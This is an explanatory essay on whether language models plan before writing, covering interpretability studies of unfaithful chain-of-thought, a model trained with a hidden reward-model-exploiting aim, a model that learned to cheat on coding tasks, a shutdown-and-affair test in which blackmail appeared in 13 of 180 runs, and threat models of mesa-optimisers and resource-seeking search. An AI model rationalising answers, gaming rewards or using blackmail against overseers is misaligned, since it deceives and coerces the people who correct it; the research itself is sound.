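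## Do models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning?

Chatbots often write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that leads up to an answer. A model that can choose a rhyme and then write a line towards it might also choose an answer and then write reasoning to fit it. Readers naturally assume that the answer comes from the reasoning, so this could mislead developers who read chains of thought to check why a model does what it does.

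### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Using the same kind of attribution graph as for the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku settling on an answer before writing out its reasoning on an arithmetic problem. The model had to multiply 5 by cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly. In one version of the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku's chain of thought put the cosine at 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

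The graph traces the 0.8 to the user's suggestion. Features for "4" and "5" feed into features for dividing by 5 and for the result, "4 / 5 → 0.8", which make the digit 8 more likely. Suppressing any of these groups weakened the ones after it, and suppressing "4", "5" or the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the suggested answer was changed, Haiku consistently produced steps that ended at the new one.

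This is a clearer case of backward planning than most rhymes. The prompt gave Haiku the answer, 4, but not 0.8, which the model had to work out from that answer and a multiplication it had not yet written.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with two other prompts. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Haiku computed the square root of 64 and got 8, whatever answer the user suggested. When asked for cos(23423) with no suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it does not have. The graph for that prompt shows no sign of a calculation, so its answer was probably a guess. The method could have missed something, though, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines.

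The researchers picked these three prompts by hand and already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion. They show that a model can start from an answer and write reasoning that leads to it, but not how often this happens.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Earlier evidence came from models' behaviour. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models justified biased answers with plausible explanations that left out what had driven the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in test questions and found that models disclosed using them in fewer than 20% of cases. These results show that the explanations were incomplete, but not when the models arrived at their answers.

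Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The questions asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

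Their probe is a single direction, the average activation on questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average on those it answered "no":

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The more closely a new activation's direction matches w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe was scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

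They also tested how much the models needed their written reasoning. In one test, they replaced it with an ellipsis and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they altered it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B differed from task to task.

| Task | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers that changed without reasoning | Answers that changed after wrong reasoning |
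|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did best on tasks where written reasoning helped least and worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On logical deduction, the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78. This would be expected if the models recognise an anachronism as they read the question but work out a deduction while they write.

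The last column shows that many of these early answers were not fully settled. Gemma 2 9B could spot anachronisms well without reasoning, yet it switched its answer in 70% of cases when given reasoning that pointed the other way. Across the five models, the switch rate on this task ranged from 52% to 78%. Cox and colleagues describe these answers as formed before the chain of thought but open to revision.

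The probe may also detect something less specific than an answer. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A model that detects the iPhone has in effect found the answer, but this is a fact about the question, as with Dong and colleagues' probes of whole responses. The model need not have any intention about what to write.

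### Changing the answer and watching the reasoning follow

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the model's answer by steering with it at every token the model generated. This changed the answer more often than adding a random direction of the same length did. In one example, Gemma or Qwen had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi taking a free throw, a basketball shot, was plausible. When steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

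Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the model makes up a false premise to support its answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model gave true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. One model stated that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest".

The steering evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Cox and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning wherever steering had produced a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200 classifications, 47 were confabulation, 40 were non-entailment, and 108 were incoherent reasoning, with false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Steering often seems to have damaged the model's reasoning in general. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may just have pushed it towards the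 word "yes" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer as a better test.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A linear probe could predict with high confidence whether the model would call an external tool before it had begun its response, and in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering changed this decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When it did, the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

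Cox and colleagues got a different result with GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe did much worse than on the other models for every task except anachronisms, and even on anachronisms, steering hardly changed the answers. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, because training rewards them for writing reasoning that leads to correct answers. The two studies used different models and methods, and choosing whether to use a tool may be easier than answering the question, so the results do not settle how reasoning models behave in general.

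### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two of the largest open models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. It used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU mainly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

Three methods tracked the answer through the chain of thought. A probe predicted the final answer from the activations up to a given point. Forced answering cut the reasoning off at that point and made the model choose an option. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had indicated, if any.

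On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the model's choice with high accuracy from the start, long before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions that model's text revealed the answer somewhat later than its activations did.

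Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The term implies more pretence than their experiment can show, since a person who suspects the right answer and then checks it would show the same gap between belief and writing. But they do have good evidence that further reasoning rarely changed the answer on easy questions. When they stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident, it wrote up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

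Some of the visible deliberation was real, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the expected answer. The timing matched less well, so a particular change of mind in the text may not mark where the prediction changed.

Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the final MMLU answer was generally easier to read early in the reasoning when the model was larger. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Larger models have probably memorized more of the answers, so they may recall an answer that a small model has to work out. A chain of thought that a small model needs may therefore be mostly redundant for a larger one.

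A third study, *Why2Speak* (2026), found that the decision came late in models that choose whether to act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision about as well as a text-only baseline, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.631. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC jumped to 0.976. By then the probe might only be detecting what the model had just written, so this result could not show that the decision came before the text.

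### A probe may be reading the next word

A probe in the middle of a chain of thought could also predict the final answer just by detecting the next word. Reasoning about several options usually means naming them, and the activation just before an option's name has to contain that name for the model to write it. If that option is the final answer, the probe would be correct even if the model had not yet settled on it.

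Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities. They built a task in which a model follows a chain of rules to choose among several candidates, all of which appear in the prompt in the same role. They looked at correct responses in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token just before the wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another of the same form to predict the final answer.

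For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second only 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 86.7% and 24.0%. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. On this task, then, the probe mostly detected a word the model was about to write.

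The probe might have been too weak to detect the answer, so Han and colleagues planted an artificial signal for it in the activations. The probe detected this signal even at a tenth of full strength, so it was not completely insensitive. However, a model might encode its real answer differently from the planted one.

Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. With a probe that had access to all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option to be mentioned. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' result that MMLU answers are available early. But the model, task and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, and an attempt to match them failed because one of the probes did not train reliably. Han and colleagues therefore don't claim to know what caused the difference.

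Together, the studies suggest that when a model settles on an answer depends mostly on the kind of question. Models tend to have an answer early when they can recognise or recall it, and to work it out in writing when it depends on several steps. The exceptions are not yet well understood, and the probes were better suited to some models and tasks than to others.

### How much can a model work out silently?

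A model can settle on a correct answer before it writes out its reasoning only if it can find that answer without writing anything. Its ability to answer without written reasoning therefore limits how much of its written reasoning could come after the answer is chosen, though a model could still settle early on a wrong guess.

Comparisons from 2026 show that written reasoning can greatly improve small models' accuracy, even on short problems. On Han and colleagues' two-step rule-following task, Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8% right when it had to answer at once, no better than guessing, and 51.1% when it could reason in writing. On logic puzzles about the order of five or seven objects, where guessing would give 16.7%, Qwen3.5-4B got 58.0% right without written reasoning and 85.0% with it. So the model could solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning, which helped with many others.

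In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers looked for the silent steps themselves. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All three models are newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote the carrot couplet.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the activation there would change the model's final activations at the same and later tokens, then averaged over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and the lens gives every token in the vocabulary the score

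softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where h is the activation and W is the model's own output matrix. The logit lens, which researchers used on Leela, is the special case in which J changes nothing. The averaging is meant to find words the model could say in many situations, whether or not it is about to say them.

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They swapped the unwritten middle step in the same way on 50 similar questions, and the answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

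Opus 4.5 could also do a longer calculation without writing out the steps. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it answered 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers. Each step used some of the network's depth, so only a limited number of steps can fit into one forward pass. A model that writes down 21 can start the next pass with that result already computed.

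The researchers then removed the ten most active word directions at each token across a band of layers, sparing the words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and recall simple facts, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the strongest version of the test. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

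The model is also limited in how much it can represent at once. When it read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six at any point. It could represent two concepts at once when asked, but it struggled to solve a multi-step arithmetic problem while representing another concept. These results reflect what the lens can detect, and it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

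The same study includes a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This resembles the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is a single example, and "light" might favour "morning" because the two words often occur together.

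A model can also produce an answer that it never represents as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together. The graph showed separate pathways for the letters, and no feature for the completed word contributed to the output. The model decoded the word correctly, though it had about a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong, as in "BOMBO". The lack of a representation of the whole word also helps to explain why the model did not refuse the request at that point.

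### A hidden aim

The examples so far concern answers that the prompt asks for. A model could also have an aim that applies to every response, and Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one. They gave it texts describing a fictional study of the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. According to these texts, reward models prefer, for example, recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

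The model also began to exploit biases that it had only read about, which suggests that it was trying to get high scores from reward models in general. For example, it had read that reward models prefer poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. It added such a verse about 85% of the time, although its training had never directly rewarded this.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that represents the biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only on mentions of the fictional study. But when they formatted each of 100 short questions or statements as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain texts.

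The model therefore represented what its aim was about before it wrote anything, and it did so in response to the conversation format, whatever the question was. The features then combined with others specific to the topic. In the poem example, they combined with poetry features to make the words "And now", which introduce the extra verse, more likely. Suppressing them cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

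In another conversation, a user asked for a list of law schools. After giving the list, the model told the user in 42% of samples to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

The evidence from the chocolate example was more mixed. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", and suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". But in the graph, most of the support for chocolate came from features that respond to recipes in general. Training had directly rewarded the model for recommending chocolate, so it had apparently also learned to do this without relying on the aim.

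This work comes close to what Hanna and Ameisen recommend for finding goals outside the text, since it starts with a broad concept instead of one later word. Lindsey and colleagues also had unusual advantages, because they knew what to look for and Marks and colleagues had given the model documents that named the aim, so there was a clear concept to find. They caution that their method could easily miss a concerning aim in another model, and that finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

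The Jacobian lens also revealed the same hidden aim. At the start of the model's response, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not show either word.

But a word in the lens does not by itself establish an intention. In another experiment, researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its response. Many of these words were already there after the model had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may at first have reflected what it had read rather than anything it was trying to do.

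Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar difference between what it represented and what it did in a test where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and fragments of "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words that marked the situation as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and still refused on ethical grounds in most. Whether the model acted on the option it had represented in advance therefore depended partly on what else it represented.

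## Did earlier writers expect next-token predictors to plan?

Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its couplet. When Anthropic published the couplet in 2025, writers on AI risk had already been arguing for more than a decade about whether a system built only to answer questions or predict text would have to plan.

These writers use "planning" to mean two things. A system can output a plan, as a route finder does when it prints directions. It can also plan while computing its output, as Haiku did when it represented "rabbit" before writing "like". Some writers claim only that one or both kinds will appear once systems become capable enough. An experiment can support one of these claims without being evidence for or against the others.

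### A tool that shows its plan

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on making advanced AI safe. In an objection that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to drive it.

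According to Karnofsky, agents and tools differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. He argues that programmers can choose either version whenever the calculation is a separate step, as it is in most software. In his view, a tool wants nothing and so has no reason to deceive anyone.

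Calculating A is already planning, so he was not predicting that a safe system would do no planning, and finding a plan inside a language model does not refute him. His argument depends on whether people can see the plan and decide what to do with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had rejected a similar idea in a 2008 post, "Dreams of Friendliness". In the passage Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argues that even a system that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick good answers from an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that existing software already does powerful optimisation while remaining a tool.

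The two men were partly discussing different kinds of plan. Karnofsky's tool plans a solution to the user's problem, such as a route, whereas Yudkowsky's system also plans its own work, such as what to look up and which candidates to examine. Any program with more options than it can score must search selectively. A route finder cannot check every path across a continent, so its programmers give it a rule for which roads to explore first. That rule affects the answer, but the program does not have to represent the rule as a goal or plan to improve it. The need for selective search is therefore a good argument that an answering system must optimise, but a weaker argument that it must have goals.

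Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Karnofsky complained that a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, often cited to show that advanced AI would have goals, defined AI as something that has goals and acts on them in the world. Under that definition, no experiment could find an AI without goals. Karnofsky also thought that a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on "oracle" AI (a system that only answers questions) assumed that an oracle would be an agent trapped in a box.

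### Does a neural network keep the plan and the display separate?

Leela's policy network is the closest to a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, of the systems researchers have examined for lookahead. His examples of tools include the chess program Rybka. With search switched off, Leela's network assigns a probability to every legal move, and a person could read the list and choose a move.

However, the list does not show the lookahead behind the probabilities. In the forgotten puzzles, a user who saw only the ranking would not know that the network had represented the winning line. Karnofsky also expected a tool to show the intermediate outcomes of its preferred action, but nobody trained Leela to do this, and researchers needed patching and probes to recover even part of the line.

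Karnofsky's tool displays a summary of a calculation that has already finished, whereas a language model's description of its reasoning is another output of the same network. When Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, it derived a cosine from that answer and then presented the cosine as a step towards it. This example is not evidence that Haiku meant to mislead the user, but it shows that an explanation can be misleading without the "intentional trickery" that Karnofsky saw no reason to expect.

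He is "not highly confident" that intelligence always involves listing actions and scoring them before carrying any out. He also accepts that some routes to general AI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Training a network by gradient descent is arguably another such route, since the developers never write the planning step and cannot simply display its result on a screen.

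He did expect tools to be the default form of general AI, because nearly all existing software could run that way. A chatbot that only returns text fits part of that prediction, since a person reads the answer and decides what to do. It doesn't fit the part about "transparent views" into the system's reasoning, because researchers can so far recover only some of that reasoning.

### A planner inside the tool

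The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. If a human who checks a trading program's decisions accounts for half the delay, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process, so there is pressure to remove the human. This argument is about how people will use AI, and it would hold even if the system did no planning.

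The other reason is that systems that can take actions will also be better at learning and inference. Gwern supports this with a short proof. An agent can always choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It compares the best possible systems of each kind and does not show that training a predictor will produce a planner.

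He makes a more direct claim about planning in the computation, writing that an intelligent tool will have "built-in search processes and planners", which might discover dangerous strategies while working out how to plan. He quotes at length from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes software that starts by planning its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. If the software is capable enough, its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Bostrom concludes that tools versatile enough to replace superintelligent agents may need very powerful internal search, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge from this search unintentionally.

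The language-model experiments support a small part of this. Hanna and Ameisen found a component in Qwen-3 models that represents "accountant" in order to choose "an". Base models could also choose the right article, so next-token training alone can apparently create internal planning that developers did not design.

The plans found in these experiments are still far from Bostrom's example. They concern the text the model is writing, such as its last word or next step, while the plans in his example concern the search itself and the resources it uses. No experiment on language models described so far has found a model using a representation of its own future computation to organise that computation, but none was designed to look for this, so the claim remains untested. Bostrom also does not say what level of ability would be high enough, so it is hard to count a negative result in a small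 model against him.

Gwern also uses "action" in a much broader sense than most people who write about planning. His examples include a network selecting which parts of its input to attend to and how long to compute before answering. By this standard, every transformer takes actions internally. Qwen-3's end-of-line features, for instance, direct attention back to the previous line's rhyme. This retrieves a sound but need not involve any plan for the words in between. Evidence of actions in this broad sense is therefore not evidence of planning.

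An ordinary transformer cannot use more layers on a difficult token, but it can do more computation by writing more tokens before answering. The models that Boppana and colleagues studied did this inefficiently on easy questions, since they kept writing after they had in effect settled on an answer.

### Did Gwern expect prediction alone to be enough?

Much of Gwern's essay suggests that planning would come from something added to a next-token predictor, such as a search procedure or further training. He describes a network trained to predict the next character of a text. It can write reasonable samples by picking likely characters one at a time, but he says that exploring longer sequences before choosing produces better ones. One such method is beam search, which keeps several partial continuations, extends each and drops the least promising. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the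 whole text can improve the result further.

Gwern's example from the board game Go follows the same pattern. AlphaGo's network first learned to predict the next moves in human games, and he says it played at a professional level at that stage. It became superhuman only after playing against itself.

He adds that networks trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies too poor for any human to have played in the training data, because their predictions may become worthless in unfamiliar positions. Two of the lookahead results look like examples of this. Leela overrode winning sacrifices in positions that its training had probably never included, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding models could not recover after choosing a wrong node. Both fit Gwern's view that learning from good examples leaves gaps, but neither shows that a model has to act in the world to fill them. A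 change in training was enough to fix the path-finding failure.

The rhyme and article results count against the view that planning must always come from outside the model. Haiku wrote its couplet by taking the most likely token at each step, with no program exploring alternatives. But its developers had trained it further after next-token training, so its planning may not come from next-token training alone. The base Qwen-3 and Gemma models are better evidence of what that training produces, and they show much simpler planning.

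Gwern later added that the danger of a planner inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. He points out that imitation learning is a form of reinforcement learning from fixed data.

Role-play alone is weak evidence that a model plans internally. A model can write a scheming character's lines by predicting what such a character would say next, just as it can write a rhyming couplet by improvising. GPT-3's imitations show that a predictor can produce text that describes plans and sounds purposeful, but not whether it worked out a later line before writing an earlier one. Testing that would take experiments like those on Haiku.

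### Predicting text that somebody else planned

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, contrary to what people often assumed, that a model trained on human writing could at best become as capable as the humans who wrote it. Someone making up a nonsense word can pick anything, but a predictor has to work out which word that person will pick. Similarly, a web page might list the product of two large primes followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the page could easily multiply the primes, but a predictor would have to factor the product.

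One of his examples, which bears on planning, is that much of the text on the internet took people hours or days to compose, but a model has to predict each token in as many serial steps as it has layers. "A human can write a rap battle in an hour," he writes, whereas training rewards a model for predicting it on the fly.

Yudkowsky's claim is about how difficult the task is, and he does not say that the model would choose its rhymes in advance. But his argument gives a reason to expect some representation of later words, since good predictions of a planned text depend partly on what its author was planning.

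This can be put as a formula. Let s be the text so far, w the next word, and r the word that will end the line. Then

p(w | s) = Σ p(r | s) × p(w | s, r),

where the sum runs over all possible endings r. Suppose that, after a first line about a carrot, a predictor gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 as the ending and "habit" 0.4. At some point in the line, "like" has a probability of 0.5 if the ending is "rabbit" and 0.1 if it is "habit". The predictor should give "like" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the next word does turn out to be "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 88%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

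A network could therefore learn to represent likely endings because doing so improves its predictions for the middle of the line. Several endings could be active at once, as "rabbit" and "habit" were in Haiku, and none would have to be favored. When the same network writes a couplet, these representations would influence its words and so meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, even though the network had learned them to predict how other people's lines end.

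This is only one explanation of the couplet. A predictor of this kind should represent each ending about as strongly as its probability warrants, while a writer who has already chosen an ending would represent mainly that one. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing the strength of each ending's features at the line break with how often the model goes on to write that ending.

The formula also suggests that if "like" were equally probable whatever the ending, the ending would drop out of the sum and the network would gain nothing by representing it. A noun strongly affects whether "a" or "an" comes before it, whereas most words in a line of verse are compatible with many rhymes. This could be one reason why Qwen-3 14B plans ahead when choosing "a" or "an" but does little to fit the middle of a couplet to its rhyme.

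Predicting the rap battle is easier than it sounds under teacher forcing, because the model is given the author's actual previous words, which narrow the choice by the end of each line. The hardest predictions come earlier in the line, where the text gives few clues to what the author intends.

Yudkowsky's point about serial steps holds up better. Wu and colleagues showed that a transformer can do some work in advance at earlier tokens, which is called pre-caching. But each layer reads only what earlier positions have computed up to the same depth. When the model reads a fixed text, pre-caching lets it do more work in parallel, but the longest chain of computation still cannot exceed the number of layers. Writing its own tokens lengthens the chain, so a model that drafts a rap battle in a long chain of thought is no longer working entirely on the fly.

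### Harder than being human?

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the model's training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected in the comments on his essay. One argued that a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done, so predicting a person's visual input well enough to get through life as a typical human might be harder than predicting text moderately well. Defenders answered that he meant only that next-token training continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human ability.

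The narrower claim seems right, but we can infer little from it about what a network will learn. One commenter mentions the objection that we can't infer a particular system's ability from the best possible score, because the system has its own limits and architecture. The path-finding models failed to learn a kind of lookahead that training rewarded, which shows how large the gap between the best possible performance and a system's actual performance can be.

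Yudkowsky's argument implies that a more capable predictor always has something left to gain, and Wu and colleagues' Pythia results are consistent with larger models gaining more from preparation. But the argument does not predict which kind of planning will appear or at what size. Recall of "an" improved steadily with size in Qwen-3. However, Gemma-2-9B uses the line break in couplets, while the larger Gemma-3-12B does not. The first result fits a general claim that planning grows with scale and the second is hard to reconcile with it, but none of these writers made a claim precise enough for either result to confirm or refute.

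Yudkowsky also argues that a network trained on a different and harder task than a human's would probably not think as humans do. The planning experiments provide little evidence about this, because similar results can come from different processes. A human poet might also represent a rhyme and then write towards it, but Haiku formed its candidates in parallel within a single forward pass, and Qwen-3 seems to retrieve the sound it needs near the end of the line.

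### Two meanings of "can't plan"

The apparent disagreement between some critics of language models and the planning experiments depends on what the critics mean by planning. Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue from the constant time a model takes per token, use the word to mean solving problems, such as finding a valid sequence of moves in Blocksworld. Their argument doesn't require a claim about whether the model represents later tokens.

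The argument from limited computation per token is strongest for problems that need a lot of search. If a model does at most C operations per token, it can do at most n × C operations over an answer of n tokens. At a trillion operations per token, a 100-token answer allows 10¹⁴ operations. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. If the only way to solve it were to check most of them, no model with that limit could do so in 100 tokens, however well trained it was.

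This limit still allows a lot of planning, because many planning problems have shortcuts that avoid checking every combination, and a model that writes out its reasoning gets more operations with every token. The limit also allows the simpler, heuristic planning that Maar and colleagues defend, so it does not conflict with the couplet.

In chess, Leela's lookahead fades with distance, and its full search solves puzzles that the network alone gets wrong. Both results are what one would expect from a network that can look ahead but has a fixed amount of computation. The lookahead may also fade because moves further ahead are less certain and matter less to the present choice.

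The experiments also show that whether a model solves a problem is poor evidence of whether it planned internally. Leela can represent a winning line and still play another move, and Gemma-2-2B completed its couplet without any sign that it had chosen the rhyme early.

The claim that a model represents no later word at all is easier to test, and the evidence contradicts it. Haiku represents the rhymes it plans, and Qwen-3 represents upcoming nouns that determine its choice of article. Ma and Rui's control on ordinary text could still support the weaker claim that models write most of their text without choosing the words far in advance.

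The claim that language models can't solve planning problems is about their performance, so experiments on their internals cannot settle it. Those experiments mostly used small models and short tasks, so they provide little evidence about what the strongest systems of 2026 can do, especially when those systems can reason at length or call other programs.

The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" is too vague to test. It accurately describes the training objective and the output of each forward pass, but not how the network arrives at its prediction. Lindsey and colleagues could test their own expectation because they had specified the position where Haiku would choose its rhyme.

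## Would a predictor that plans also try to shape the world?

Two warnings from 2019 went further than the claim that predictors would plan. One was that training might produce a system with its own goal, and the other was that a predictor might influence events to make its predictions come true. Both concern effects outside the text, whereas the plans researchers have found in language models mostly concern the next few words.

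### A goal that the developers did not choose

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a design that worked was done by the person who designed it.

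Gradient descent searches for parameters that give a low loss, and most trained networks apply those parameters without doing any search themselves. But the parameters could also make a network run its own search, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Nobody specifies its objective, because training keeps whatever objective gives good results on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but gave them brains that pursue other aims, so some people decide not to have children.

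They use a simple model to explain why training might favour search. Training can spend a total amount P of optimisation, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. If the network does an amount x of searching whenever it runs, and f(x) is what training has to spend to build that ability, each situation receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to divide its tuning among all N kinds of situation, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it is in. Suppose each unit of search uses up 10 units of training that could have gone to tuning. With 5 kinds of situation, adding a unit of search means 2 fewer units of tuning for each kind, so fixed rules do better. With 100 kinds, each loses only 0.1 units, so search does better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes many questionable simplifications. For example, it treats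 a unit of search and a unit of tuning as equally useful.

Their other arguments conflict when applied to language models. To predict human writing, a network may have to model people who are pursuing goals, and it could reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. But a limit on running time favours stored rules of thumb over search, and a transformer has such a limit because it runs a fixed number of layers for each token.

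They also guessed that a simple game-playing network with no search program attached would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Leela's policy network plays well and looks a few moves ahead, but nobody has shown that it searches a tree. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network comes closer to the definition, because it builds routes and discards those that fail. But as far as the experiments show, it uses the routes to solve levels, which is what its training rewarded.

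The danger is that a model learns an objective that matches the training objective only during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and nobody could tell which until they tested it in a maze with blue doors.

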